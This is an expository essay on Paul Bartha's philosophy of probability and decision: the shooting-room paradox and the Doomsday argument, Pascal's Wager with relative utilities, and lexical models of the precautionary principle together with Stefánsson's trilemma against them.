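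Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, count the presumptuous philosopher as a defect and propose a rule to avoid it. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability of selecting you from everyone who exists. If Alice was born in Wales and has no idea how many people live there or in the United States, her birthplace raises the probability that Wales has the larger population from 1/2 to 3/4, but gives no direct evidence about the total number of people. The rule therefore doesn't automatically favor a crowded universe. But if two hypotheses agree about the past and differ only in how many people will ever live, the probability that someone with your memories exists is the same on both, while the probability of selecting you is smaller on the hypothesis with more people. The rule therefore appears to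 bring back the Doomsday shift with nothing to cancel it.

### Inside the shooting room

Leslie's shooting room puzzle illustrates the Doomsday reasoning. In the version that Bartha and Hitchcock use, an executioner calls one person into a room and rolls two dice. On a double six, everyone in the room dies and the game ends. Otherwise the person leaves and nine new people come in for the next roll, then ninety, then nine hundred, and so on. The population is infinite, so the executioner never runs out of people, and a double six eventually comes up with probability 1. When it does, the people in the room are 90% of everyone who ever entered, or all of them if it happens in the first round.

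George is called to play a game in which he dies only if two fair dice land on double six, so he puts his probability of dying at 1/36. His mother, Tracy, later hears that he played and that the game is over. Nine out of ten players died, so she puts the probability that he died at 0.9. Yet both already knew that the game had probability 1 of ending, so learning that it has ended should not change the probability.

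*The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets* (1999) resolves this by examining how the executioner chooses people. Suppose he gives everyone a different draft number, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and calls them in that order. Tracy's answer assumes that George was equally likely to have any number. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it includes countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. George certainly has some number, so the probabilities of the draft numbers must add up to 1. But if they are all equal, they add up to 0 when each is 0 and to infinity when each is positive, however small.

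George's probabilities must therefore fall towards zero as the numbers get higher. For example, he might give probability 1/2 to number 1, 1/4 to number 2, 1/8 to number 3, and so on. If Tracy shares these probabilities and hears that the game lasted three rounds, she should think that George was almost certainly among the first ten people and survived, with only about a one in a thousand chance that he died. But whatever George's number is, his life depends on one roll of the dice, and when Tracy averages over all the possible lengths of the game, her probability that he died is exactly 1/36. Bartha and Hitchcock prove that this happens with any countably additive prior.

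They were not satisfied with this, because George and Tracy have no reason to favour low numbers. The Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti had used a similar case, a lottery with infinitely many tickets, to argue against countable additivity. He thought a rational person should be free to give every ticket the same chance. Bartha returned to the lottery in a 2004 paper, "Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery", arguing that one can drop the rule for this lottery and keep it for most other purposes, after a small change to the betting argument usually given for the rule.

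### How 0.9 becomes possible

To see what equal chances would mean, Bartha and Hitchcock start with a finite game, an idea they credit to Richard Johns. The population is finite, everyone is equally likely to have each draft number, and the game stops after a fixed number of rounds even if no double six has come up. Suppose the limit is three rounds and people play the game 46,656 times, with each result coming up exactly as often as expected.

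| Result | Games | People called per game | People called in all | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double six in round 1 | 1,296 | 1 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Double six in round 2 | 1,260 | 10 | 12,600 | 11,340 |
| Double six in round 3 | 1,225 | 100 | 122,500 | 110,250 |
| No double six | 42,875 | 100 | 4,287,500 | 0 |
| Total | 46,656 | | 4,423,896 | 122,886 |

Exactly 1 in 36 of the people called die. Among those called in games that end with a double six, about 90% die. George and Tracy are both right, because Tracy knows that George's game ended that way, and only about 3% of the people called are in such a game.

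Raising the limit hardly changes that 3%, although it makes a game much more likely to end in a double six. With a limit of 200 rounds, over 99% of games do. But the rare games that reach the limit without a double six are so large that they contain nearly all the people called.

For the unlimited game, Bartha and Hitchcock use non-standard analysis, a branch of mathematics that includes infinitely large whole numbers and infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. If m is an infinitely large whole number, each draft number can have the same probability, 1/m. Given that George takes part, the probability that the game ever ends is then 5/162, or about 3%. This fits the other two figures, because 1/36 divided by 0.9 is 5/162. Before George was called, the probability that the game would end was 1. It falls to 5/162 when he is called, and Tracy's news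 raises it to 1 again, which raises his probability of dying from 1/36 to 0.9.

Ordinarily no evidence can lower a probability of 1. It can here because "George takes part" has no positive probability in the usual sense, so the usual formula for conditionalizing doesn't apply. Bartha and Hitchcock explain their alternative with a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a square board. The chance that it lands exactly on the horizontal line through the middle is zero, but if it does, the chance that it is in the left half is surely 1/2. This can be justified by thickening the line into a strip, comparing areas, and letting the strip shrink. The definition of surface area that first interested Bartha in mathematics uses the same trick.

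The solution uses infinitesimals only as a tool. George and Tracy's final probabilities, given that George takes part, are ordinary real numbers, and nobody needs infinitesimal degrees of belief. These probabilities are finitely additive, meaning they add up over finite lists of events but not always over infinite ones.

### What equal chances cost

Van Fraassen's Reflection principle says that your present degree of belief in a claim should equal the average of the degrees of belief you expect to have later, provided that you expect to learn and reason properly. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* uses the principle against William Eckhardt's earlier work on the puzzle. Eckhardt seems to allow a player a degree of belief of 1/36 before the roll and about 0.9 after the game, while being sure that the game will end, which would violate the principle. Bartha and Hitchcock avoid this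 problem because George, once called, gives the game only a 5/162 chance of ending, and 5/162 × 0.9 is 1/36, his degree of belief before the roll.

But their solution violates Reflection elsewhere. Suppose someone is about to tell George his draft number. If it is 57, he is in round 3, and the dice will eventually end the game with probability 1. The same is true of every other number. George therefore knows that he will soon be certain that the game ends, yet he now gives this a probability of 3%.

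*Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* finds a related problem with the chance that George survives and the very next group dies. Based on the dice, this chance is 35/36 × 1/36, or 35/1296, which is about 2.7%. On Bartha and Hitchcock's solution, the game ends with probability 5/162 and the group before the last makes up 9% of the players, so the chance is 1/360, or about 0.3%. They relied on the dice for George's own roll, so they need to explain why he shouldn't rely on them for the next one.

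Keeping countable additivity also causes problems. If everyone in the population gives probability 1/2 to having number 1, a bookmaker can offer 1,000 of them an even bet of one dollar that they do. Each of them thinks the bet is fair, but at most one can win, so together they lose at least 998 dollars. The paper attributes all these problems to the infinite expected number of players. Each round has ten times as many people as the one before and a 35/36 chance of following it, so it adds almost ten times as much to the expected number. If the chance of surviving a round were less than 1/10, the expected number would be finite and the paradox would disappear.

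### Back to Doomsday

Leslie meant the room as a model of a growing population. If each generation is ten times as large as the last, most people who ever live belong to the final one, and he concluded that we should expect to be in it. On Bartha and Hitchcock's analysis, we are in George's position, not Tracy's, because we haven't heard that the game is over. Being called makes a long game more likely, just as existing makes a large total population more likely in their reply to the Doomsday argument. In both cases, they assume that nobody arranged for us to be there. If the executioner had rolled all the dice beforehand and rigged the draft so that George was sure to take part, their calculation would fail.

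The infinite version of the game also has something in common with Bostrom's objection about an infinite universe. George is certain at first that the game will end, yet merely being called makes him 97% sure that it will go on for ever. But the Doomsday problem with two possible human totals doesn't require infinite populations. With at most 200 trillion people, as with at most three rounds, equal chances are ordinary probabilities. The reply to Doomsday can therefore hold even if the solution to the shooting room fails, although it still depends on assuming that you might never have existed.

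## Infinite value and catastrophe in decisions

Bartha's work on decisions also began with a problem about infinity, Pascal's Wager. He told Guerrero that the Wager fascinated him, although he doesn't think it succeeds. Most people, he said, are "much more interested in infinitely bad things". He then realized that arguments for preventing environmental catastrophes have the same structure as the Wager and face the same objections.

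### Pascal's table

Pascal argued that you should bet on God, by taking steps that might lead you to believe, if you think there is any chance that God exists. With invented figures for the worldly outcomes, the decision table looks like this:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | 8 |
| Wager against God | 10 | 10 |

If q is the probability that God exists, wagering for God has an expected utility of q × ∞ + (1 − q) × 8, which is infinite for any positive q, however small. Wagering against God has an expected utility of 10.

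In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, Bartha (2007) answers two objections to this argument. One, from Edward McClennen, is that infinite utility doesn't fit with the rule of maximizing expected utility. Infinite utility violates three of the conditions on preferences that justify the rule:

- A gamble should get better if one of its prizes does. But a 50% chance of salvation is worth ∞ whether the other prize is one dollar or a million.
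- A gamble should get better if the chance of its better prize rises. But a 1% chance of salvation and a 99% chance are both worth ∞.
- Continuity requires some gamble between salvation and an outcome worth 0 to be exactly as good as an outcome worth 1. But the gamble is worth 0 if the chance of salvation is zero and ∞ if it is any larger, so it is never worth 1.

Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff raised the other objection, and Alan Hájek developed it. Suppose you flip a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. You have halved your chance of salvation, but half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin flip has the same expected utility as the outright wager. Hájek adds that even trying your best to avoid believing has infinite expected utility, as long as you might end up wagering for God anyway.

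George Schlesinger's suggested repair is to choose the act with the better chance whenever two acts offer the same prize. Bartha thinks this is right but looks ad hoc without a general theory of preference to support it.

### Hájek's dilemma

Hájek argued in 2003 that every repair of the Wager has a drawback. Adding to infinity doesn't change it, so nothing could be better than salvation, as Pascal believed. But multiplying infinity by a positive probability doesn't change it either, so deciding by coin flip whether to wager for God is as good as wagering outright. If the value of salvation has both properties, the Wager is invalid.

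One could instead give salvation the value ω, an infinite number in John Conway's system of surreal numbers. Half of ω is less than ω, so the coin flip is now worse. But ω + 1 is greater than ω, so something better than salvation is possible, and something worth ω × ω would be infinitely better. One could also give each outcome two values, one for earthly goods and one for heavenly goods, with the heavenly value taking priority. But one could then add a third value that takes priority over both. Hájek wanted a value that no addition could increase but that a lower probability would reduce, and this seemed impossible.

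### Ratios instead of values

Bartha agrees that no single number can do this, so he compares outcomes with each other. The utility of A relative to B, measured from a base outcome Z that is no better than either, is

U(A, B; Z) = [u(A) − u(Z)] / [u(B) − u(Z)]

In the umbrella example, carrying the umbrella on a dry day has a utility of 6, the best outcome 10 and the worst −4. Relative to the best outcome, with the worst as the base, carrying it is worth (6 + 4) / (10 + 4), or 5/7. A gamble between the best and worst outcomes is as good as carrying the umbrella when the chance of the best outcome is also 5/7. Relative utilities can therefore come directly from a person's preferences among gambles, without first assigning a utility to each outcome.

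This also works when one outcome is infinitely better than another. If you would give up B for any chance of A, however small, with Z as the result if you lose, then U(A, B; Z) is infinite and U(B, A; Z) is 0. Pascal would give up any worldly good for any chance of salvation, so relative to salvation the table, with a row added for the coin flip, becomes:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
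| Wager for God | 1 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0 |

Bartha proves that expected relative utility works much like ordinary expected utility for anyone whose preferences meet all the standard conditions except continuity. His rule is to maximize expected utility relative to the best outcome. If the probability that God exists is 10%, wagering for God outright scores 0.1, letting a coin flip decide scores 0.05, and wagering against God scores 0. Worldly outcomes all score 0 on this scale, but you can compare them by measuring utility relative to a worldly outcome instead.

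This also avoids Hájek's dilemma, because salvation no longer has a value of its own that a larger number could exceed. You could still ask why no reward could be infinitely better than salvation. Bartha replies that his method doesn't settle whether such a reward could exist, so a believer can consistently hold that salvation is the best thing possible.

However, Bartha's version of the Wager establishes less than Pascal's. Pascal started from the infinite value of salvation and concluded that you should give up worldly goods for a chance of it. On Bartha's definition, salvation has infinite relative utility only if you are already willing to make that trade, and he accepts that the argument does not apply to anyone who isn't. He has shown that Pascal's preferences can be consistent, but not that anyone else should share them.

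### Rival gods

The best-known objection to the Wager is that other gods might also offer infinite rewards. Wagering for any of them then has infinite expected utility, and the original argument gives no way to choose between them. On Bartha's method, if the rewards are equally good, you choose the god you think most probable. This helps Pascal, who no longer has to insist that every rival god has a probability of zero. But the original argument was attractive because it worked for any positive probability, whereas on Bartha's method you should be an atheist if you think the most probable god is one who rewards atheists.

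Bartha also considers gods who punish. Suppose Argle saves his followers and damns everyone else, while Bargle saves her followers and does nothing terrible to others. The base outcome must be the worst one, damnation. If you would not risk damnation for any improvement on an ordinary life, every other outcome scores 1, and an act's score is 1 minus its probability of damnation. Worshipping Argle is therefore the better choice, even if Bargle is much more likely to exist.

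### From damnation to catastrophe

If damnation is replaced with an environmental catastrophe, this becomes a strict form of the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up the basic idea as "better safe than sorry". Regulators had often waited for proof of harm, as they did with asbestos and lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

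Bartha describes the precautionary principle as a tripod made up of a threshold for how bad the harm must be, a threshold for how much we must know about it, and a precaution to take when a threat meets both thresholds. This description leaves open what to do when every option threatens a catastrophe. Stefánsson and Martin Peterson had both argued that no coherent decision rule could express the principle, as Stefánsson (2024) recounts in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*.

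In "Modeling Precautionary Decisions", his presidential address to the Canadian Philosophical Association, Bartha argued that what counts as a catastrophe is relative, and that a catastrophe can be local. His example was Northern Gateway, a proposed pipeline to carry bitumen from Alberta to Kitimat, British Columbia, where tankers would have taken it out through a treacherous channel. Larry Nooski, a leader of the Nadleh Whut'en First Nation, said nothing would ever persuade his people to take that chance. Bartha compared this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton said they could not go on if there was any chance of this, however small. They continued after their calculations convinced them there was none.

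Bartha sees this refusal to trade as the hallmark of precautionary reasoning. He told Guerrero that many people would call it irrational, since anyone who gets into a car accepts some risk of being paralysed. He thinks people with well-structured preferences should often use ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, but that for some big, one-off decisions it would be wrong to adopt a theory that makes such a refusal irrational from the start.

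### The lexical model

In 2021 Bartha and DesRoches proposed a model in which the utility of an outcome has two components. The first is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and the second is an ordinary utility for everything else. Such a utility is called lexical because you compare outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, using the second component only when the first is tied. Bartha's deliberately unflattering example is a tenant for whom living more than five kilometres from UBC is a catastrophe. The tenant would choose a damp basement 4.9 km away over a beautiful apartment 5.1 km away.

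The expected value of the first component is minus the probability of catastrophe. The best option is therefore the one with the lowest probability of catastrophe, and ordinary expected utility breaks ties. Adding 1 to the first component gives the score from the Wager with damnation.

Suppose option A has a 1% chance of catastrophe and an ordinary value of 100, and option B has a 0.9% chance and an ordinary value of 0. The ordinary values count whether or not the catastrophe happens.

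| | Lexical expected utility | Expected utility with catastrophe at −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.01, 100) | 90 |
| B | (−0.009, 0) | −9 |

B is better under the lexical rule, and A is better under expected utility. If the catastrophe were worse than −100,000, B would be better under expected utility too. But if the two risks differed by only one in a billion, the catastrophe would have to be worse than −100 billion. No finite utility for the catastrophe makes the two rules agree in every such case, so the model cannot satisfy continuity.

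Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that value really has this structure. Bartha and DesRoches argue that the model describes how people actually reason about precautions and is useful when a decision can't wait for exact probabilities and utilities. They don't rely on the claim that value really has this structure. Their defence is reasonable when one option is clearly riskier than the other, but weaker when the risks are close. The whole decision then depends on which risk is slightly smaller, and that may be the hardest thing to find out.

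### More than one catastrophe

Bartha says that a case like Northern Gateway is simple because only one catastrophe is possible. He says it might not even require the precautionary principle, since cost-benefit analysis could also reject the pipeline if the risk were high enough. In *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), Daniel Steel and Bartha extend the model to several possible catastrophes and prove results about how to divide resources among them.

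If the catastrophes are equally bad and more than one can happen, the rule is to minimize their expected number. If a single one would be so final that nothing afterwards mattered, the rule is to minimize the probability that any happens. These rules can favor different policies. Suppose that under one policy, two catastrophes have a 10% chance of happening together and no chance of happening separately. Under another, each has an 8% chance of happening, but they can't both happen. The second policy has the lower expected number, 0.16 against 0.2. But it has a 16% chance of at least one catastrophe, against 10% for the first, so the first policy is better if either catastrophe would be final.

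Bartha has used the model on several real problems:

- *COVID lockdowns.* A government could focus on deaths and set aside quality of life. It would have to count deaths caused by the lockdown itself, such as suicides and deaths from missed medical treatment, as well as deaths from the virus. Bartha expects this to recommend stronger measures against COVID deaths than cost-benefit analysis would.
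- *Climate targets.* A stricter limit on warming makes a climate catastrophe less likely, but a country that exports fossil fuels might regard the result as an economic catastrophe. If the two are equally bad, the country should tighten its target until the next step would raise the probability of one by as much as it lowers the probability of the other. In a paper on temperature targets, Bartha and his co-authors argue that even these countries have reason to seek a fairly aggressive target.
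- *Old-growth logging.* If the catastrophe is the loss of a viable old-growth forest in British Columbia, logging should stop when it starts to make that loss more likely. Cost-benefit analysis might allow loggers to cut everything except a small grove for visitors, while Aldo Leopold's land ethic might forbid any logging that spoils the forest's beauty.

The logging result holds only if cutting the first trees adds no risk of losing the forest. If every tree cut made that loss even slightly more likely, the rule would forbid all logging, unless stopping risked some other catastrophe.

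Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) generalize the model to include ethical catastrophes. Authorities have used the precautionary principle to stop men who have sex with men from giving blood, because HIV is more common in this group. This raises the question of whether the principle is being used to justify discrimination.

Bartha told Guerrero that this work is "at the alpha stage" and that he wouldn't dare to apply it too directly. He also listed AI extinction among the catastrophes people now face, but did not analyse it.

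### One more patient

Stefánsson argues that the lexical model faces a trilemma whenever the harm comes in degrees. Suppose a government counts 1,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its health advisers agree that without a lockdown there would be at most 999, and it decides that the economic benefit of staying open outweighs this harm. A fringe expert then predicts 1,000. Nobody trusts this expert much, but the prediction might be right. Under the lexical model, no economic benefit, however large, can now justify staying open. The model therefore makes the difference between 999 and 1,000 patients enormously important, though it is trivial for society as a whole.

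Stefánsson points out that even if the hospitals could treat exactly 999 patients, only one patient would go without care.

The government could instead make the threshold vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. A series of policies could then start with one that puts 900 people in intensive care, with each later policy adding one patient and enough economic benefit to make up for it. The government should prefer each policy to the one before it, up to one with 1,500 patients, which is clearly a catastrophe. But the rule ranks the first policy above that one, so the government's preferences form a cycle.

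The government could avoid this by saying that somewhere in the series it is unclear which of two neighbouring policies is better. If the government may choose either, the circle remains possible. If it may choose neither, and those are its only options, it is paralysed. The lexical model was meant to save the precautionary principle from this kind of incoherence and paralysis.

Stefánsson grants that his examples are unrealistically precise and that the model may still lead to better decisions in practice. He also acknowledges that the trilemma may arise from the precautionary principle itself, in which case the model represents the principle accurately.

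### Small catastrophes

Bartha's work on this problem includes the *Synthese* article "Hypersensitivity and the Lexical Precautionary Principle". Hypersensitivity is the philosopher Theron Pummer's term for cases where a slight difference in one respect makes a radical difference in another, and Stefánsson uses it for the jump between 999 patients and 1,000. Bartha told Guerrero that a sharp cut-off is the wrong way to think about the principle, because each death is "a kind of little catastrophe". He said the problem disappears in a more sophisticated model.

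If each death counts as −1 in the first component, the expected value of that component is minus the expected number of deaths. A fringe expert who has a 1% chance of being right about one extra death adds only 0.01 to that number. Without a threshold, there is no jump at 1,000 and no vague boundary that could make the government's choices circular.

But if money counts only in the second component, a policy that achieves even a tiny reduction in expected deaths, such as 0.01, is still better than one that saves any amount of money. Stefánsson thinks it more plausible to call every death a catastrophe than to call only the thousandth one a catastrophe, but he denies that one death is a catastrophe for society.

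Bartha could answer that large economic losses also cause deaths, or are catastrophes themselves, and so belong in the first component. This would make the model's recommendations more reasonable. But the more ordinary losses he moves into that component, the more the model resembles the cost-benefit analysis it was supposed to replace.

Stefánsson also gives a version of the trilemma for catastrophes that are all or nothing, such as human extinction. Before the Large Hadron Collider started at CERN in 2008, a few critics feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. CERN's safety review found no danger, but Stefánsson doubts that anyone could be absolutely certain of this. If the collider added any risk of extinction, the lexical rule would forbid it whatever its benefits. The rule could ignore probabilities below some limit, but a sharp limit would again make a tiny difference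 in probability decisive, and a vague one would bring back the circle or the paralysis.

Bartha suggests that research at CERN might be needed to prevent some other catastrophe, so stopping it could be risky too. The rule would then permit running the collider if stopping it were riskier. But the decision would still depend on which of two tiny probabilities was larger, and the benefits to physics could matter only if the two were exactly equal.
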